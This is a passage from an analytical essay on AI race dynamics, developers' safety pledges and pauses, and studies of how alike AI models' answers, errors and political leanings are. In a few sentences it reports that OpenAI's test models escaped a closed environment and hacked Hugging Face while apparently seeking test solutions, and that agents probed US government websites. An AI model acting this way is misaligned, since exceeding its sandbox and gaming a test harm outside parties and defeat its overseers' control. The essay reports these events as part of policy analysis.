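The other two cases give the teams more information. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. If everybody knows everybody's capability, the best team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, written Δ. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

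| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving enmity reduces the danger wherever there is any. Ignorance of capabilities is always safest, a result they call counter-intuitive, though full information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. They add that secrecy may prevent the trust that an agreement needs. An open release lets every rival measure exactly how good the published AI system is, so by the model's logic it could increase race risk even if nobody misused the system.

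Adding teams does not always raise the risk of disaster. With no information, μ = 2 and enmity e = 0.5, up to four teams all take full precautions, and teams start to cut precautions only when there is a fifth. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. But at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five helps only if the risk with two is already about 5 per cent or lower.

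The full-information case has another exception, probably the most important one for policy. The leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so a team far behind doesn't affect it. More teams are dangerous on average because they tend to narrow that lead. A company that resells somebody else's model isn't in the race, and neither is an open-weight developer well behind the second-best team. The number of providers, which pluralists want to increase, is therefore different from the number of developers close to the lead.

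The model is simple. It has one race and one prize, no customer leaves after an accident, no government intervenes, and nobody learns from a near miss. Even at the highest enmity, no team regards a disaster as worse than losing. A newer preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, relaxes that last assumption. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, it describes a race between two players in which the harm from losing control of AI can outweigh the benefit of winning. Four situations can arise, depending on the size of that harm, the gap between the players, the winner's advantage and doubts about whether the prize exists: both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. In the last situation, the laggard stops racing if it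 comes to see catastrophe as more harmful, but not if its supply of chips is cut.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Developers' conduct in 2026 tests these assumptions. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a safety policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in February 2026.

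In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains its changed commitment with reasoning close to the race model. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded in the same passage that this had not yet happened. It therefore changed its commitment because of what it expected rivals to do, which is how teams reason in a Nash equilibrium, and not because a particular rival had cut its precautions.

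In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed rivalry, but also tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and a political climate hostile to regulation. It added that the strictest protections might be impossible for a single company, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". One executive put more weight on competition, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

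Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in the new policy. It also promised to meet stricter standards where it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing so too. In the model's terms, Anthropic offered to leave the equilibrium if the others left at the same time.

The policy's history also contains evidence against the model, which assumes that competition can only reduce safety. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own in 2023. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then usually take more interest in it. He is not a neutral witness, but the mechanism is plausible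 where researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. He also admits that a safety-minded company has more influence when it leads, but that its leading speeds up the whole field.

### The July letter

In July, employees of the leading AI companies described the pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories on the published list. It warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then outrun human control. It said that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

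The signatories did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what should follow. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", in a comment quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

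The letter shows that many people inside these companies believe the motive that Armstrong and colleagues assume is real. It doesn't show how much the motive has reduced safety work, because it gives no case of a company skipping a precaution to keep up with a rival.

About a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and data. Gold (2026) reported the incident for CNN in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The models had been given a test of hacking skill and were apparently looking for the solutions.

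### Amodei's September essay and the pauses

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He wrote that a commercially driven race to the bottom could make these risks worse. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

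Amodei's critics accept some of his argument but distrust him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a handful of unregulated companies racing for market share is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would protect established companies from newcomers. In the race model, a slowdown that froze everyone's position would benefit the leader. This is a reason to discount Amodei's account of his motives, but it doesn't settle whether he is right about the danger.

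Developers had already paused some training and testing. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and had delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites.

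Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot represent any of this, because each team sets its safety level once and the first disaster ends the game. Real companies can survive a near miss and become more cautious without waiting for a treaty. But the August pauses were short and covered only part of each company's work. The two companies also slowed down around the same time, which limited what either could lose to the other. Neither has shown that it would accept a long pause while its main rival continued.

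### Open releases or closed rivals?

Rivalry among a few closed developers, together with the behaviour of their own systems, explains these episodes better than open releases do. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge applied to any leading developer, whether or not it published weights. The July letter was about automated research inside the leading companies. The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, and the pauses followed failures inside closed companies. The American Conservative says open models may be the greatest long-term challenge to Anthropic's business and notes that Amodei doesn't mention them.

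Open releases may still have an indirect effect by helping followers catch up. Amodei's main reservation about slowing down is that China might overtake the United States, and several Chinese companies publish their models' weights. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow the American lead. One way they follow is *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Distillation also works on closed models, so much of it could continue even if the United States banned publishing weights.

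The same estimate weakens the case against slowing down. If following the leaders gives Chinese developers about six months of progress, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers will have older models to learn from and the gap may hardly change. The race model assumes that a team that slows down loses ground by the full length of the delay, but a leader may lose much less ground to an imitator.

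This evidence is a problem for the restrictive argument, which holds that a market with few providers reduces race risk. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judges that just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the frontier, and they still feel the pressure. In the race model, two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities have a 42 per cent chance of disaster at μ = 2. Removing the rivalry altogether would require a single developer or an agreement that binds all the leading ones.

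### A single developer

In the race model, a team with no rival loses nothing by taking every precaution. But the model assumes the team knows how dangerous its system is. A real developer can be wrong about that, and without competitors, nobody else has both comparable experience building such systems and an interest in pointing out the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest member of a group decides for everyone. The rule lifts the unilateralist's curse but doesn't protect the group from the tallest member's errors.

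Those errors would also reach everyone. Suppose each provider has a 5 per cent chance of building some serious falsehood into its system. With one provider, there is a 5 per cent chance that every user hears it and has no other AI system to compare. With five independent providers, the chance that at least one system contains such a falsehood is about 23 per cent, but the chance that all five do is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Adding providers therefore raises the chance that at least one fails, which is the concern with weapons, and lowers the chance that all of them fail, which is the concern with belief lock-in, unless the providers fail together.

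Supporters of open weights make a similar argument about security. A July letter signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, warned that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of these companies have a commercial interest in open models, but the argument is strongest in the case of a single developer. OpenAI signed later, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has named excessive concentration of power as one of the two main risks of AI, alongside loss of control (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

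Evaluators, as well as competitors, can provide outside checks. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack, and the evaluators in Amodei's plan would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. A single developer could also admit such evaluators, but keeping them independent is difficult. The American Conservative alleges that one of METR's funders has personal ties to Anthropic's leadership, and reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that offends one of several developers can still work for the others, but it would have no other client if there were only one developer and that developer paid for its own evaluation.

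## Comparisons of what different AI systems say

Having several providers protects users from shared falsehoods only if the providers' errors are independent. Researchers have put the same questions to many AI systems and compared the answers to find out how independent the systems are. The results help show whether more providers would mean more views, as pluralists hope.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

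Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 requests from chatbot users that have many acceptable answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They gave 100 of these to 25 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. To compare the answers, they used *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that related texts get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two lists match, from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

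Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Sometimes even the wording matched. When asked to advertise a range of phone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". For each request, Jiang and colleagues also identified the 50 answers that were most similar to one another. These came from about eight different models on average, whereas they would all have come from a single model if every model had its own distinctive answers.

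Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures have no proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues' only reference point was pairs of answers to *different* requests, which score about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will beat that, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These scored about 0.70 to 0.72 at the median. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them passed 0.8, the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues take from the original paper, so a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers contain the same idea. (The lower figure comes from having a language model sort the answers by idea, and the higher one from sorting them by their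 embeddings.)

Part of the effect remains after this test. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of pairs of answers scored above 0.8 even under a setting meant to add variety, which is two to three times the rate for different ideas. But those pairs came from one model answering repeatedly. The averages for different models start at 0.71, which is about what different ideas score, so there is weaker evidence for repetition across models than within a single model.

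The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the model made no difference to the answer, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody has measured what 25 truly different writers would produce.

Schaeffer and colleagues put the request about time to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. The figure was 90.2 per cent in older answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. The remaining answers were spread across many rare comparisons, but Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that the answers are diverse. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Answers about time were among the least varied of those for the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

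The rare ideas matter most for belief lock-in, and rewording the request made them more common. The most effective wordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the most common idea's share from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could classify. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly. A user can therefore get some variety from a single provider, but must think to ask for it.

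### A comparison with people

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of them. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, avoided this problem by using prompts that volunteers had already answered, usually with about three answers per prompt. They chose 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages and had 23 open-weight models answer each one 50 times. The mean similarity was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from two different models, and 0.657 for answers from two different people.

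Answers from one model are therefore more similar to each other than human answers are, by 0.857 − 0.657 = 0.200. Taking answers from different models reduces similarity by 0.857 − 0.750 = 0.107, just over half of that gap. Adding more models of the same kind would not close the rest. If a user takes one answer from each model, every pair of answers comes from different models, so the expected average similarity is 0.750 with two models or ten.

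All three groups of researchers used the same embedding program, so their scores fit roughly on one scale:

| Pair of answers | Similarity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| To different prompts | about 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| To one prompt, from two people | 0.657 | Davey and colleagues |
| To one prompt, from models, with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
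| To one prompt, from two models | 0.750 | Davey and colleagues |
| To one prompt, from two models | 0.71 to 0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| To one prompt, from the same model | 0.857 | Davey and colleagues |

The prompts and models differed, so small differences between rows mean little. But models' answers with different ideas score higher than two people's answers do, so part of the gap between models and people may come from how models write rather than what they claim. In Davey and colleagues' data, the models' answers were also four times as long as the people's. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model and the volunteers, but Davey and colleagues did not repeat this check for answers from different models.

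Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than those of two people. The other eight pairs each included at least one of two tiny models that often produced nonsense outside English. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models, and it is one of the three languages that the models translate into worst. In general, the better a model handled a language, the more repetitive its answers in that language were. Davey and colleagues don't claim that competence causes repetition. If it does, answers will become less varied as models improve.

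They tested no closed models, and three answers per prompt are a small sample of humanity. Also, not all variation in human answers comes from differences of opinion. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites an experiment by Rath, Resnick and Savage in which people selected sentences from a text. Different people chose different sentences, but the same people also chose differently when they repeated the task later.

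### Why similarity is not a count of viewpoints

An embedding mostly captures what a text is about. "The voting age should be 16" and "The voting age should not be 16" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings can be very similar even though the sentences contradict each other. Two arguments for the same conclusion can have less similar embeddings if one is about fairness and the other about turnout.

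An average similarity score can also hide a minority view. Suppose two answers with the same idea always score 0.90 and two with different ideas always score 0.70. If nine out of ten answers agree and one dissents, 36 of the 45 pairs score 0.90 and nine score 0.70, which gives an average of 0.86. Ten answers that all express the same idea, in wordings varied enough to score 0.86, have the same average, but the two cases are very different for belief lock-in.

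Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked the scores against human judgement in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. (This is a different Qiu from the one behind the feedback-loop model.) Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.417 with embedding similarity and 0.606 with sentence-by-sentence matching, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

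They then compared 18 models on 25 measures. On each measure, 1 means two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 means their answers are no more alike than answers picked at random. The models scored 0.905 on embedding similarity, 0.805 on sentence matching and 0.341 on a measure of shared phrases. So different models mostly make the same points in different words. Embeddings exaggerate how alike the models are, but sentence matching comes closest to measuring what the answers claim, so its score of 0.805 should give pluralists little reassurance.

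The trend over time also depends on the measure. Qiu, Hu and colleagues report that Patel and colleagues (2026) found models becoming more alike in embedding similarity between 2023 and 2026. Qiu, Hu and colleagues themselves compared five model families from 2024 to 2026 and found that models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Many of their measures concern form, such as the use of lists or the way an answer opens, so this does not mean that the models' opinions moved apart.

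### Shared mistakes

When questions have right answers, researchers can compare models' errors directly, without embeddings. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the results of two large multiple-choice tests. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would give 33 per cent. On the other test, which covered 349 models and usually offered nine wrong answers, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. So if a user checks a model's wrong answer with a second model that is also wrong, the second will often give the same answer.

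Models agreed more in their errors if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. Accuracy mattered too, and on the test with 71 models it mattered more than ownership. A shared company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while making one of the two models more accurate by one standard deviation raised it by about 5.5. The best models were therefore the most likely to share their mistakes, even when different companies had built them. (Some of these "mistakes" may be errors in the answer key, which good models would naturally agree on.)

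Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings had been random and independent. Every employer was filling the same job, and some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to it, so not all of the models' agreement was error.

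Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that such results depend on how we expect independent models to behave. If two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly and their errors are independent, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60 per cent of the rest right, we would expect them to match on 76 per cent of questions, although neither has influenced the other.

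When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess agreement in the same two tests disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement vanished because "difficult" then meant "difficult for OpenAI's models". It reappeared as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure where it is most complete. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

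Their baseline also counts shared misconceptions as difficulty, because it treats each possible answer as a separate item and rates a wrong answer that nearly every model chooses as a difficult one. This may suit a statistician, but perhaps not a user who asks a second system for its opinion. That user needs to know whether the second system would correct the first, and the raw agreement rate measures that whatever the cause. The baseline matters more to a government that wants to make systems more diverse. More companies won't help if models fail together because some questions are hard for everyone, but different training material might help if the cause is that they learned from the same material.

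### Why the models are alike

Shared training data is the simplest explanation for similar answers from different AI systems. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study its effects mathematically for programs that sort cases into two classes. They distinguish errors caused by random choices during training from errors caused by gaps in the data. Retraining on the same data can fix random errors, because another run may turn out differently, but it can't fill the gaps.

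Suppose that one text in 1,000 contains evidence against a popular error, and that a developer trains on 1,000 texts. The chance that none of them contains the evidence is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If five developers train on the same 1,000 texts, the chance that all of them miss it is still 37 per cent. If each collects its own 1,000, that chance falls to about 0.7 per cent, but a single developer with all 5,000 texts would have the same chance of missing it. In this example the reduction comes from the additional data, so splitting the market helps only if the new companies collect new texts.

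Experiments also suggest that the repetition comes from the training data. Developers first train a *base model* to predict huge amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that most of the repetition was already present after the instruction stage, and that later preference training added little. They then trained one of Meta's base models, Llama 3.1 8B, to write metaphors, using no examples about the five topics they planned to test. The model still favoured one comparison for four of them.

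In another experiment, Fortier and colleagues added a single example to the training data. When the example used a comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the model's answers. When the comparison was odd, such as "Time is a sandwich", the model ignored it and kept writing about rivers. The model adopted the odd comparison only when the training data contained five to seven copies. They conclude that instruction training reveals and amplifies habits from the base model but doesn't create them. They demonstrated this in detail only for metaphors and one small model, and a first check suggested that the frequency of a phrase in the original text can't fully explain the habits.

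Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and found that the raters often disagreed about which was better. The automated scorers that developers use in later training matched human ratings less well when raters disagreed or liked several answers equally. A model trained on these scores may learn to prefer one answer when people would have accepted many.

Models also learn from each other's output. Jiang and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of similar answers, but could not test it because companies keep their training data secret. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two, and common web text alone seems unlikely to produce such a close match. None of these studies measures how much weight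 developers give to rivals' output, the quantity *u* that could bring lock-in back among five separate providers.

If AI systems give similar answers mainly because they share training text, a new company that trains on the same web pages would add little variety. It would also add another set of safeguards that might fail, and perhaps another competitor in the AI race. A company that trained on neglected archives or on languages that others ignore could add more variety, even if its systems were much less capable than the leading ones.

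### Political questions

Political views have far more to do with belief lock-in than metaphors and phone cases do, and many models lean the same way politically. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) used the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on one scale from economic left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. Every model it tested fell in the left-libertarian quarter, with very little variation. The paper tentatively attributes this to shared online text from mainly Western sources. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites similar results. Sakhawat and colleagues (2026) placed 96.3 per cent of models in that quarter, and Dormuth and colleagues (2026) found more than 75 per cent agreement with left-wing parties on a voting guide for Germany's 2025 election. The paper also cites Peng and colleagues (2026), who report that neither a model's size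 nor its openness predicts its position.

These tests are limited because a model that must choose "agree" or "disagree" may still explain both sides fairly when a user asks about a real policy. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* argues that the bias that researchers find depends on how they measure it. It cites Exler and colleagues (2025), who shifted a model's score by 3.5 points just by translating the German questions into English.

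Models from different countries differ more on international politics. The paper cites Buyl and colleagues (2026) and Pan and Xu (2026) for the view that models reflect their creators' ideology, with Chinese models favouring centralized government and Western ones liberal democracy. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, including the Arab Spring and the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's model consistently supported the Chinese government's positions, while the others mostly opposed them.

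The two findings are compatible, because models can give similar answers to a questionnaire about taxes and personal freedom but different answers about Taiwan. A second provider from the same country may therefore add little to the range of views a user sees on domestic politics, while one from a rival country may add a great deal on foreign affairs.

The language of a question can affect the answer as much as the choice of model. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* found that changing the language shifted a model's position more than any other rephrasing it tested. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the strongest left-libertarian leaning in English, and more centrist or right-leaning answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian, depending on the model. But *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that asking in Russian,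 French or Chinese made only a marginal difference to answers about disputes between countries, so the effect seems to depend on the subject and the models.

Where the effect exists, a single provider can give different views to different language communities. This would preserve alternative views worldwide, but someone who asks in only one language would not come across them. The result would resemble Gooen's closed camps, divided by language instead of political party.

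### What models leave out

A model can also narrow opinion by withholding information. For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models, in the six official UN languages, about political figures. They distinguish *hard censorship*, where the model refuses or returns an error, from *soft censorship*, where it answers but omits or plays down something important. They found censorship in all three groups of models. Most of it was tailored to the provider's domestic audience, and it rarely took both forms at once.

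Soft censorship poses a greater risk of belief lock-in than refusal does, because users have no sign that anything is missing. Users who are refused an answer at least know to look elsewhere.

Chinese models have received the most attention, partly because Chinese law requires providers to filter content. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics in Chinese and 20 harmless ones for comparison. It describes one type of censorship in which DeepSeek's service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

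Some refusals have good reasons, so researchers need a way to separate rules that guard against physical danger from rules that restrict political viewpoints. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) does this by removing the political content from a request and asking again. If the model then answers, the political content, rather than any physical danger, probably caused the refusal. In one of the paper's examples, the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 refuses a request that is sensitive in China but answers a comparable one about France. A provider could drop a rule like that without making it easier to build a weapon.

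Western models also refuse political questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites Urman and Makhortykh (2025), who found that Google's chatbot Bard refused 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 per cent in English. It also cites Haman and Školník (2024), who recorded a refusal rate of 79 per cent for Google's Gemini during the 2024 European elections.

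Such comparisons are the pluralist's best evidence that more providers can mean more views. Models from different countries leave out different things, so a person who consults both a Chinese and an American model can learn what each omits. This requires that both systems be available where the person lives and that the person have some reason to compare them. A reader who trusts one system's smooth but incomplete answer has no reason to consult another.

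### Modified open-weight models

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so published weights might widen the range of views even if the original developers all think alike. The variety appears very large, since *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face.

Many of these models are closely related. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and changes them by further training, compression or merging with other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes a family of 146 models descended from a single IBM model, and *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models that trace back to one version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The total number of models on the platform is therefore a poor measure of the number of independent sources.

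Models in the same family also resemble each other in content. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found a significant resemblance within families, and in Kim and colleagues' larger test, a shared base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points. That increase was modest compared with the average agreement of 42 per cent, which suggests that models from different families were already making many of the same mistakes.

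Political omissions can also pass from one model to another. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Naseh and colleagues (2025), who found that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persisted across languages and carried over to models distilled from it. Running the model on one's own computer avoids filters that exist only in the company's service, such as one that replaces an answer with an error message, but it does not remove omissions the model learned in training.

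Fortier and colleagues' experiment with metaphors suggests that further training can remove some of these habits. One odd example had no effect, but several copies of it did. A developer who wants a model to express a neglected view would therefore probably have to train it on that view deliberately and repeatedly, and most derived models are made for other purposes, such as running on cheaper hardware or working in a specialised field. Published weights make new viewpoints possible, but somebody has to notice which views are missing, supply the training material and persuade people to use the resulting model.

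## Studies of users: narrowing of ideas and persuasion

AI systems that give similar answers narrow a society's opinions only if people adopt those answers. Researchers have looked for signs of this in chat logs and in records of human forecasts. They have also measured how much one conversation with an AI system changes a person's mind.

### A year of chat logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for their feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models on a website over twelve months. If the loop exists, the range of ideas in users' own messages should shrink, and it should shrink faster after each new model version arrives.

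To measure that range, they had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change". They arranged the resulting 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader clusters towards the root. Two concepts are closely related if the smallest cluster containing both of them is small. Let n be the number of concepts in the whole tree, and m the number in the smallest cluster that contains both members of a randomly chosen pair. The diversity of a set of messages is then

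D = 1 − log(average of n/m) / log n

D is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. When D is 0.5, a typical pair shares a cluster of about 2,300 concepts. The main analysis covered only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

Diversity on those concepts fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, it fell for both models. Users may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference on moral and political subjects.

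They then tested whether the slope of the trend changed abruptly when the website switched to a new version of a model, fitting one curve to the data before each switch and another to the data after it. Most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt change suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the slope fell at all three switches they could test. But at the last GPT-3.5 switch, four of the five other measures showed no significant change.

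Such a bend could also appear if different people began using the site. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1 per cent of users and estimated how each person's diversity changed with every version update, allowing for the date, the language and other factors. They used six measures, and all six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030). The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and one estimate was practically zero. The two significant measures sort concepts into the same set of topics, so they don't confirm each other independently.

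Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence because another change around the same date could produce the same bend, and because they don't know why diversity dropped. A new version might give longer answers or handle some tasks better, and users would then write different messages even if the model had learned nothing from them. OpenAI may never have trained on the WildChat conversations, so the argument also assumes that they resemble ChatGPT use in general. An experiment would give better evidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run one with their own users, or that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter the answers some people see.

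A more basic problem for studying belief lock-in is that the measure counts the subjects users discuss, not their opinions about them. A person who defends the death penalty and a person who attacks it both contribute the concept "death penalty". The range of subjects users discuss could therefore narrow or stay the same whether or not their opinions converge. Because the website offered only one company's models, researchers also can't use its logs to tell whether people who use several providers keep a wider range of ideas.

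### Do forecasters copy the models?

Forecasts are easier to study than chat messages because they are numbers that can be checked against later events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. He asked three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate the same probabilities. He wanted to know whether the models make the same errors, and whether human forecasters have picked up those errors.

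Correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. He calculates that three models with such similar errors are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, though the usual formula gives about 1.2. Some questions dated from 2019, so the models might have learned the answers in training, but leaving out the 154 most suspicious questions hardly changed the result.

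However, his way of measuring errors produces high correlations even between unrelated forecasts. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so any two forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome. If half of all events happen and two people forecast by independently picking random numbers between 0 and 1, their errors will have a correlation of 0.75. The models' correlations are therefore weak evidence of shared bias until somebody calculates the human figure in the same way for the same questions. Better evidence of shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

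To test whether the models' bias had spread to people, Spiro took 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but this might be only because the models' forecasts and the crowd's later ones were both closer to the truth than the crowd's earlier ones. When Spiro allowed for movement towards the actual outcome, the crowd had moved only about 2 per cent of the distance towards the models' forecasts, a shift that was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

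This result can't rule out an influence. The plausible range runs from about −3 to +7 per cent of the distance, and Spiro calculates that the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he observed. The second forecast came only two months after the launch, when the models he used to represent AI advice did not yet exist. Metaculus publishes a median that favours recent forecasts, so a minority of people could copy a chatbot without changing the median.

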